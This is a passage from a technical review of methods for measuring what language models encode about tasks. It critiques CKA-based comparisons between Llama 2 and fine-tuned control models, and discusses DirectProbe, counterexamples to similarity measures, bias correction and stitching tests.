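Similarity between the original model and the controls was high in the early layers and generally fell with depth. In the middle and upper layers it varied widely between tasks. It was high for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, commonsense reasoning and answering factual questions from memory. It was low for translation, summarisation, reading comprehension, coreference and turning structured data into text. Zhao and colleagues infer that learning to predict the next token is enough for a model to encode the first group of tasks well, but not the second.

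This inference depends on how well each control model learned its task. The sentiment control was only 79.0% accurate on the film reviews in SST-2, while the linear probe that Di Palma and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B reached 95.3% on sentences from the same collection. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the sentiment control could have been much more accurate. A control model that learned little from fine-tuning would remain similar to the original for that reason alone. To check what the controls had learned, the researchers had to use accuracy, F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L, the same kind of mixed metrics that the method is meant to avoid.

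### Three groups of layers

The multi-task model's similarity to the controls followed a different pattern, which Zhao and colleagues used to divide its layers into three groups.

| Layers | Name | Similarity to the control models | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | Lower than the original model's on many tasks | General representations that all tasks can use |
| 10–15 | Transition | High on all tasks | Representations become specific to the task |
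| 16–32 | Refinement | Still high, but less so | Further adjustment towards the answer |

The multi-task model differed most clearly from the original model on tasks such as translation, where it stayed similar to the controls from layer 10 to layer 32.

Other measurements support a change around layers 10 to 15. From there on, the multi-task model needed more dimensions than the original to account for 99% of the variance in its representations. Two-dimensional maps also showed the task clusters separating more clearly. The researchers also scored the reading difficulty of each task's instructions as a rough measure of how specialised the vocabulary was. In the multi-task model, the correlation between reading difficulty and similarity to the controls rose quickly between layers 10 and 15, then levelled off. The correlation was much weaker in the original model.

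The evidence for calling layers 1 to 9 "shared" is weaker. In these layers, Zhao and colleagues interpret lower similarity to the controls as a sign of more general representations. In the upper layers of the original model, they take low similarity to mean that the model does not encode the task well. Both interpretations could be right, but the similarity scores alone can't show which one applies to a given layer.

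The researchers kept some tasks out of the multi-task model's training to test whether the pattern held for them. They describe seven held-out tasks, though their list of datasets has six: two sets of conversational questions, and one each for question types, word meanings, grammatical acceptability and mathematics. In the lower layers, up to about layer 12, the original model was slightly more similar to the controls than the multi-task model was on several of these tasks. In higher layers, the multi-task model matched the original and then became more similar to the controls. But similarity varied so much between tasks that the researchers could not identify a transition group, and they conclude that their map of the layers does not extend to unseen tasks.

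The multi-task model was also less accurate than the controls on all six held-out datasets, often by a wide margin. It scored 34.9% on grammatical acceptability, compared with 70.9% for the control, and 4.4% on mathematics, compared with 35.5%. The multi-task model was more similar to the controls than the original model was, but that was not enough to match their performance.

Zhao and colleagues list several limits. They studied one model at one size, and they left out code and other specialised domains. They also used LoRA for all fine-tuning, which may not produce the full range of changes that updating every weight would.

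### Later studies of fine-tuned models

The LoRA limit matters for comparing tasks because the amount of change that fine-tuning allows can affect some tasks more than others. *SliceFine* (2025), a study of fine-tuning small slices of a network's weights, used CKA to compare representations before and after training on six language tasks, with slices of several sizes, or ranks. On two paraphrase datasets, representations stayed close to the original even at higher ranks. On SST-2 and a grammatical acceptability dataset, the upper layers moved further from the original as the rank increased.

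The paraphrase results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, but the sentiment results fit less well with their finding that sentiment analysis is already well encoded. The gap between sentiment and paraphrase detection could be small at one rank and larger at another. The choice of fine-tuning method, like the choice of probe, can therefore affect the comparison between tasks even when the model under study stays the same.

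*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a design that can measure this effect. For each task, it uses CKA to compare the original model, a fully fine-tuned copy and a copy fine-tuned with QLoRA, a more memory-efficient version of LoRA. It compares each pair at every layer and repeats the comparisons with three random seeds.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained separate copies on sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each. On all three tasks, representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that similarity between the original Llama 2 and its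 controls declines with depth.

Li and colleagues also estimated which connections in the fine-tuned models contributed most to correct answers. The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were not necessarily the ones with the most important connections. So even an accurate measurement of how much each layer changed may not show which layers contribute most to a task.

Two other studies also found that the effects of fine-tuning are concentrated in later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests how well the next token can be predicted directly from each layer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed near zero until the last 14 layers, then rose to about 60%. *RECALL* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on different tasks and finds that their early layers remain similar while their deeper layers diverge, though less so for related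 tasks. These similarities make control models harder to use as standards. If two control models resemble each other, an experimental model similar to one will probably be similar to the other, so the score may reflect something the tasks have in common.

### DirectProbe: examining labelled points directly

Another way to avoid a conventional probe is to examine how the labels are arranged within a single model's representations. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) developed this approach in *DIRECTPROBE*, partly because probing results can be unstable. On one task about preposition meanings, they found that retraining the same classifier could change its accuracy by as much as 8 points.

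DirectProbe treats each representation as a point and groups the points as follows:

1. Start with every labelled example as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label and consider merging them.
3. Check whether the merged cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points, would overlap a cluster with a different label. If it would, reject the merger.
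4. Continue until no more mergers are possible.

If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label is split between clusters, and a perfect classifier would need a more complicated boundary.

The number of clusters is very sensitive to a few hard-to-classify examples. Zhou and Srikumar tested five representations on part-of-speech tagging with 17 labels. Four produced exactly 17 clusters, while RoBERTa large produced 1,487. Yet a linear classifier could label 99.97% of the training examples correctly from RoBERTa large, compared with 100% from the others. The researchers note that very small clusters could be removed as noise, but they kept them all for simplicity.

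They also measured the smallest distance between any two clusters with different labels, since wider gaps should make it easier to find a classifier that works on new examples. The table shows results for BERT's last layer before and after fine-tuning. "Accuracy" is the test accuracy of the best classifier they found.

| Task | Smallest distance, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
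| Preposition roles | 0.78 / 4.23 | 77.5 / 81.6 |
| Relations between nouns | 0.42 / 4.73 | 86.9 / 90.0 |
| Dependency labels | 0.35 / 1.08 | 91.5 / 94.8 |
| Part of speech | 0.30 / 0.77 | 93.6 / 96.0 |

Fine-tuning increased both the distance and the accuracy on each task. Before fine-tuning, however, tasks with larger distances had lower accuracy. DirectProbe can therefore help show whether fine-tuning made one task's labels easier to separate, but the distances don't show which task a model represents best. They also depend on the label set, because splitting one label into two closely related ones could create a much smaller gap without any change to the model.

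DirectProbe trains a linear classifier for each pair of clusters to measure the distance between them, though it doesn't train one to predict all the labels. It also needs the correct label of every point from the start. The control-model method uses labels only to train the control model, and the comparison afterwards needs only the inputs.

Comparing two models with DirectProbe depends on labels in the same way. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of label clusters in each representation, then calculated the correlation between the two lists. They found that fine-tuning largely preserved the relative positions of the clusters while moving them further apart.

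This correlation works only if each label forms one cluster, and the number of distances it uses depends on how many labels the task has. Seventeen parts of speech give 136 distances, but two sentiment labels give only one, which is too few to calculate a correlation. In translation, almost every sentence has its own correct output, so there are no groups of examples with the same label to form clusters. Researchers can still train a control model to translate and compare it with the original using CKA, which needs only two sets of representations of the same inputs.

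## Whether similar representations hold similar information

Using a CKA score to measure stored information means assuming that representations with similar geometry contain similar information about the task. However, representations with similar geometry can contain different information about the task, and representations can contain similar information even when their geometry differs.

### Two counterexamples

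Suppose a model represents film reviews with two independent numbers. One is 10 or −10, depending on genre, and has a variance of 100. The other is 1 or −1, depending on sentiment, and has a variance of 1. Suppose we then delete the sentiment number and compare the resulting representation with the original.

In the covariance formula for linear CKA, only genre contributes to the numerator, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The denominator is √(100² + 1²) × 100, or 10,000.5, so CKA is 0.99995. If half the reviews are positive, a linear probe can extract 1 bit about sentiment from the original but none from the copy, where sentiment has been deleted. Deleting genre instead gives a CKA of only 0.01, although the probe can still extract the full bit about sentiment.

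The opposite problem arises when two models hold the same features at different scales. Suppose another model uses 1 or −1 for genre and 10 or −10 for sentiment. The covariance between the two models' genre numbers is 10, and so is the covariance between their sentiment numbers, so CKA is (10² + 10²) / (100² + 1²), or about 0.02. Yet a linear probe can extract the same information from both models by giving the smaller number a larger weight.

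SVCCA does no better here, because it keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. The larger feature alone accounts for 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the smaller one. It therefore gives a perfect score of 1 even after sentiment is deleted. It gives 0 for the two models with different scales, because it keeps only genre from one and only sentiment from the other.

### CKA as an average over many probes

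These results are easier to understand through a link between CKA and probing. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA can be calculated as follows:

1. Choose a target, which assigns a number to every input.
2. Fit a linear probe for that target to each representation, with a penalty on large weights.
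3. Multiply the two probes' outputs for each input and add up the products.
4. Average the result over many targets and rescale it so that identical representations score 1.

The result equals linear CKA if the targets have the same variance at every input and their values at different inputs are uncorrelated. Each probe in this calculation maximises the match between its output and the target, minus the weight penalty, so a feature with a larger variance produces a larger output. In the film-review examples, only genre and sentiment produce any output, and the size of each output equals the feature's variance.

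| Comparison | Target | Output from the original | Output from the other representation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment deleted | Genre | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Sentiment deleted | Sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scales swapped | Genre | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Scales swapped | Sentiment | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing the sum of the products by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squares again gives 0.99995 for the first comparison and 0.02 for the second. Sentiment barely affects the first result because its output is tiny even in the original.

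If the penalty applies to the size of the outputs instead of the weights, the same procedure gives a form of canonical correlation analysis, which SVCCA uses in its second step. Every nonzero output in the table then becomes 1, and the scores change to 0.71 and 1. Small features now count as much as large ones, but the method has the same problem with small datasets that led Zhao and colleagues to abandon SVCCA.

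CKA reflects information that linear probes can extract, but it averages over all possible targets, and almost none of them are the task of interest. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could use a single target instead of the average. This would work for sentiment, where each review has one label that is easy to write as a number. Translation would need many targets, and researchers would have to decide how to weight them.

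### Tests on real models

In the first counterexample, all the task information is in a direction with little variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found something similar in BERT. They removed principal components (uncorrelated directions ranked by variance) from BERT's last-layer representations of sentences, starting with the one with the least variance. At each stage, they trained a linear probe for sentiment on SST-2 and measured how far the reduced representation was from the original.

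They called a difference detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. They also tested orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and measures the remaining error, and PWCCA, a relative of SVCCA.

| Measure | Share of components removed before the difference was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
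|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. If the labels are balanced and the errors evenly spread, the fall to 63% means the information dropped from 0.28 bits to 0.05. Over four fifths of the sentiment information was lost before CKA showed a change larger than the one between random starts.

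PWCCA reacted sooner, but it also reacted to differences that should not matter. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes distance the most consistent of the three measures in their wider tests.

CKA did better on a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, in which Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests across language, vision and graph models. No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, proposed a rival measure and ran it on the same benchmark, but CKA still did clearly best on language.

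Even on language, though, the results depend on what "similar" means. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2 with different random seeds and compared them. CKA did not predict how much two models differed in accuracy (correlation −0.06), and only two of the 24 measures had a significant positive correlation. CKA did better at predicting how much the models' output probabilities differed on individual sentences (0.48). Comparing output probabilities is arguably fairer, since two models can make different mistakes and still be equally accurate.

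Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, report a sharper mismatch between how close representations are and how well probes perform on them. They represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, as the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and as the vector of a random token. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and special-token vectors were almost at right angles, yet linear probes performed about equally well with either on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the vectors were close together, but performance differed widely.

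This study measured closeness with cosine similarity, which compares two vectors number by number. Rotating every vector in a representation by 90 degrees can make the cosine similarity between the original and rotated vectors 0, while CKA between the two representations stays at 1. Some of the mismatch could therefore disappear if closeness were measured with CKA, so the study is weaker evidence against CKA than against trusting geometry in general.

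Each test in this group compares representations of the same inputs on a single task. The tests support CKA as a reasonable way to judge which of two language models is more similar to a third. None of them checks whether a CKA of 0.8 on one task means more stored information than a CKA of 0.6 on another.

### Too few inputs

A comparison across tasks also needs a score of 0 to mean the same thing on each task. With few inputs, the ordinary estimate of CKA can be far above 0 even for unrelated representations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. If there are N inputs and both representations have P numbers per vector, it simplifies to

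CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2 7B, the approximation gives these scores for pure noise:

| Inputs | CKA between unrelated random vectors |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The formula assumes that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are closer to a worst case. If variation were spread evenly over only 50 directions, the score for 500 inputs would be 0.09.

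Murphy and colleagues show that the problem also occurs with real data. They compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so each was paired with the wrong image. The ordinary CKA score hardly changed, while a debiased version correctly fell to about zero. With the original pairing, the debiased score showed a small similarity for the brain scans and none for the magnetic recordings.

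Debiasing may not fully remove the problem. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular corrected estimator is still biased, especially for representations that vary in many directions. It proposes an estimator that also corrects for recording only some of the neurons. This second correction should matter less for language models, because researchers can record every number in a vector.

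Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary CKA formula in their study of Llama 2. Their CKA scores did not clearly correlate with dataset size, which suggests that size was not the main influence on them. But the tasks differed in many other ways that could hide an effect of size.

A more direct check is to shuffle the pairing for each task. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes doing this many times, setting the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores, and rescaling so that a perfect score remains 1. Suppose one task has a raw CKA of 0.90 and a zero point of 0.80, while another has a raw CKA of 0.80 and a zero point of 0.29. The rescaled scores are 0.50 and 0.72, which reverses the order. When the paper applied this correction to earlier results, most of the evidence from measures such as CKA that larger models converge on similar representations disappeared.

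Calibration gives every task's score a meaningful zero, but it doesn't put the scores in a common unit, for the same reason that rescaling accuracy between a baseline and a ceiling doesn't.

### When similarity guarantees equal information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every task whose answer the input determines. This holds because an answer calculated from the input can't depend on anything the input lacks.

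This version of the theorem provides very little information about language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the last token's vector almost surely identifies the whole prompt in both the original model and its fine-tuned copies, so an unlimited observer could extract the same information from all of them.

The more useful version limits the observer to a predictive family, as in the definition of usable information. If functions in the family can convert each representation perfectly into the other, any predictor that works on one also works on the other after conversion. This requires that a conversion followed by a predictor also belongs to the family, which is true of linear functions.

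Almudévar and Ortega then turn this all-or-nothing condition into a reconstruction score. They predict each representation from the other, calculate R² in both directions and take the lower value. To test how the score relates to standard measures, they trained or collected 58 image-recognition models and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. For the simple fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the score for reconstruction by rotation and uniform scaling, with an R² of 0.937, compared with 0.650 for SVCCA.

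They also tested whether similar representations could replace each other. For each pair, they attached one network's representation to the other's output layer through a small trained connection, a technique called stitching, and compared the accuracy with that of the intact network. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the intact network's accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with low reconstruction scores kept their accuracy too.

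The theorem is consistent with the first film-review example, where CKA was 0.99995 but all the sentiment information had gone, because it requires exact equivalence and the example falls just short of it. Genre accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance, so the reconstruction score is 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the sentiment. A score near 1 means that little of the variance is missing, but that small part can still hold all the information about a particular task.

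In practice, high similarity may be a more reliable sign of similar information than the example suggests. But the experiment used networks trained to classify images, and that training probably makes class differences account for a large share of the variance. Language models represent a lot besides sentiment, and the BERT results show that much of the sentiment information can be in small components. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers and leave open whether their findings apply to such models.

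The models with swapped scales fit the theory. Rotation and uniform scaling reconstruct only about 4% of the variance, but a general linear map reconstructs all of it. CKA gives a low score because it corresponds to rotation and uniform scaling, while an unrestricted linear probe corresponds to general linear maps.

In another experiment, they tested the same image representations on 100 narrow categories and on the 20 broad groups that contain them. With few exceptions, two representations were more interchangeable for the broad groups than for the narrow categories. The same two representations can therefore be more interchangeable for a coarse task like sentiment than for a detailed one like translation.

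### Equal similarity, unequal amounts

A general link between similarity and information would not be enough to support Zhao and colleagues' comparison of tasks. Suppose the original Llama 2 were exactly equivalent to its sentiment control on film reviews and to its translation control on English sentences. CKA would be 1 in both cases. But the sentiment control might provide 0.6 bits per review, and the translation control 98 bits per sentence, as in the earlier translation example. The original would then hold very different amounts of information about the two tasks, even though their CKA scores were the same.

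A defender could reply that the method is meant to measure how completely the original model encodes what the control has learned, not how much information it stores. That is a sensible aim, close to measuring a share of the label entropy instead of a number of bits. To test whether CKA measures this, researchers could divide the usable information in the original model by the usable information in each control. CKA would be a good substitute for this ratio if the two rose together along the same curve for all 60 or so tasks, but not if tasks with the same CKA had very different ratios.

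### High similarity to a copy that changed little

Since the Llama 2 controls began as copies of the original model, a high similarity score can mean either that the original already had what the task required or that the control learned very little. The second explanation may apply to answering factual questions from memory, one of the task groups for which Zhao and colleagues found high similarity. The control for Natural Questions, a dataset in this group, answered only 31.2% of the questions correctly. It may have learned little from fine-tuning, since practice at answering questions doesn't supply many of the facts needed for new ones.

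The high CKA scores are more convincing when the control performs well. The control for PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, was 94.2% accurate. If it achieved this with little change to its representations, most of the information needed for the task was probably accessible before fine-tuning. The comparison is also fairer because all the controls had the same fine-tuning method and the same limit on training steps. Still, CKA could miss a small change in the representations that greatly affected performance on the task.

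For a labelled task, researchers could determine whether the original and the control hold similar information by training identical probes on both. The probes would use the same labels and metric, so their scores would be comparable. Researchers could also fine-tune a second control on the same inputs with random labels. If it stays as similar to the original as the first control does, high similarity is not evidence that the original encodes the task.

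Klabunde and colleagues ran a related test with BERT on SST-2. They fine-tuned groups of models, randomising the labels to a different degree for each group, then checked whether each measure gave higher similarity values to models from the same group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 0.59 and a measure based on aligned cosine similarity scored 0.99. The model and the kind of fine-tuning were different, but the result is a reason to run the check on Llama.

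### What low similarity leaves open

Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave two explanations for low similarity, lack of capacity and lack of need. The swapped-scale example suggests a third, that the model may store the same information with different emphasis. Fine-tuning on translation could enlarge features that the original model already had, which would lower CKA without adding any information.

The upper layers also prepare the model's next word. A translation control is about to produce a word in the target language, whereas the original model might continue in English or repeat the instruction. Low similarity in these layers could partly reflect this difference in output, even if both models captured the meaning of the source sentence equally well.

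By contrast, the multi-task model, whose upper layers resembled those of the translation controls, translated about as well as they did. From English to German, for example, its BLEU score was 56.8, compared with 57.5 for the control. So on translation, high similarity and good performance occurred together. But this doesn't show what the original model lacked, because multi-task training could also have brought out abilities it already had.

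Stitching could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would pass the original model's representations at every token through a trained linear map and into the control's remaining layers. If the combined model translated nearly as well as the control, the necessary information must still be available in the original's representations at that layer. If it failed, the information could be missing or could need a more complex map, so researchers would have to try several kinds of map. They should also repeat the test with an untrained network in place of the original, because the control's remaining layers might do most of the translating.

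### Different inputs for each task

CKA is computed on different inputs for different tasks, such as reviews for sentiment and sentences to be translated for translation. The choice of inputs can change the score even when the models stay the same. Suppose two models each have two features. One feature represents text length and is identical in both models, while the other has a variance of 1 and is unrelated between them. If the length feature has a variance of V, CKA is V² / (V² + 1). This is 0.5 on texts of similar length (V = 1) and 0.9 on texts of more varied length (V = 3).

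The ten instruction templates for each dataset could have the same effect. Both models might represent the differences between templates in the same way, which would raise CKA without showing anything about the task.

A task's inputs are arguably part of the task, since it would be odd to judge how well a model encodes sentiment using sentences that express none. But this means a difference between two scores could come from the texts, the models or both, so researchers need a way to separate their effects.

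Running every control on every task's inputs would help separate the effect of the models from that of the texts, and it requires no further training. If the sentiment control resembled the original more closely than the translation control did on every dataset, the difference would be due to the models. If both controls were close to the original on reviews and far from it on translation inputs, most of the difference would be due to the texts. Using a single template for each dataset would show how much the instructions contribute.

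### What the last token holds

The Llama 2 study compared only the last token of each instruction because it "captures all input information". The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues confirms that, in principle, an unlimited observer could recover all of this information. But CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, not on everything that could be recovered, and those directions may contain little of the information needed for translation.

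Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that useful information can emerge as a model writes. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions, and used debiased CKA to compare its representations with an image model's representations of the pictures. Its average representation over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, and the prompt's later tokens scored no higher individually. Its average representation over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single generated token.

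This matters more for translation than for sentiment. A sentiment model often needs to produce only one word after the instruction, so the last token is a natural place to look for the answer. A translation model needs to produce only its first word at that point. It can attend to the source sentence again as it writes the rest, so it doesn't need to encode the whole translation in one vector.

Comparing the same token in both models is consistent, and the low scores show that fine-tuning on translation changed that token's representation. Wang and colleagues studied agreement with pictures, not translation, so their result only suggests what to test. Researchers could give the original and the control the same source sentence followed by the same reference translation, then compare the two models at every token. If translation still had much lower similarity than sentiment, the choice of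 the last token would not explain the difference.
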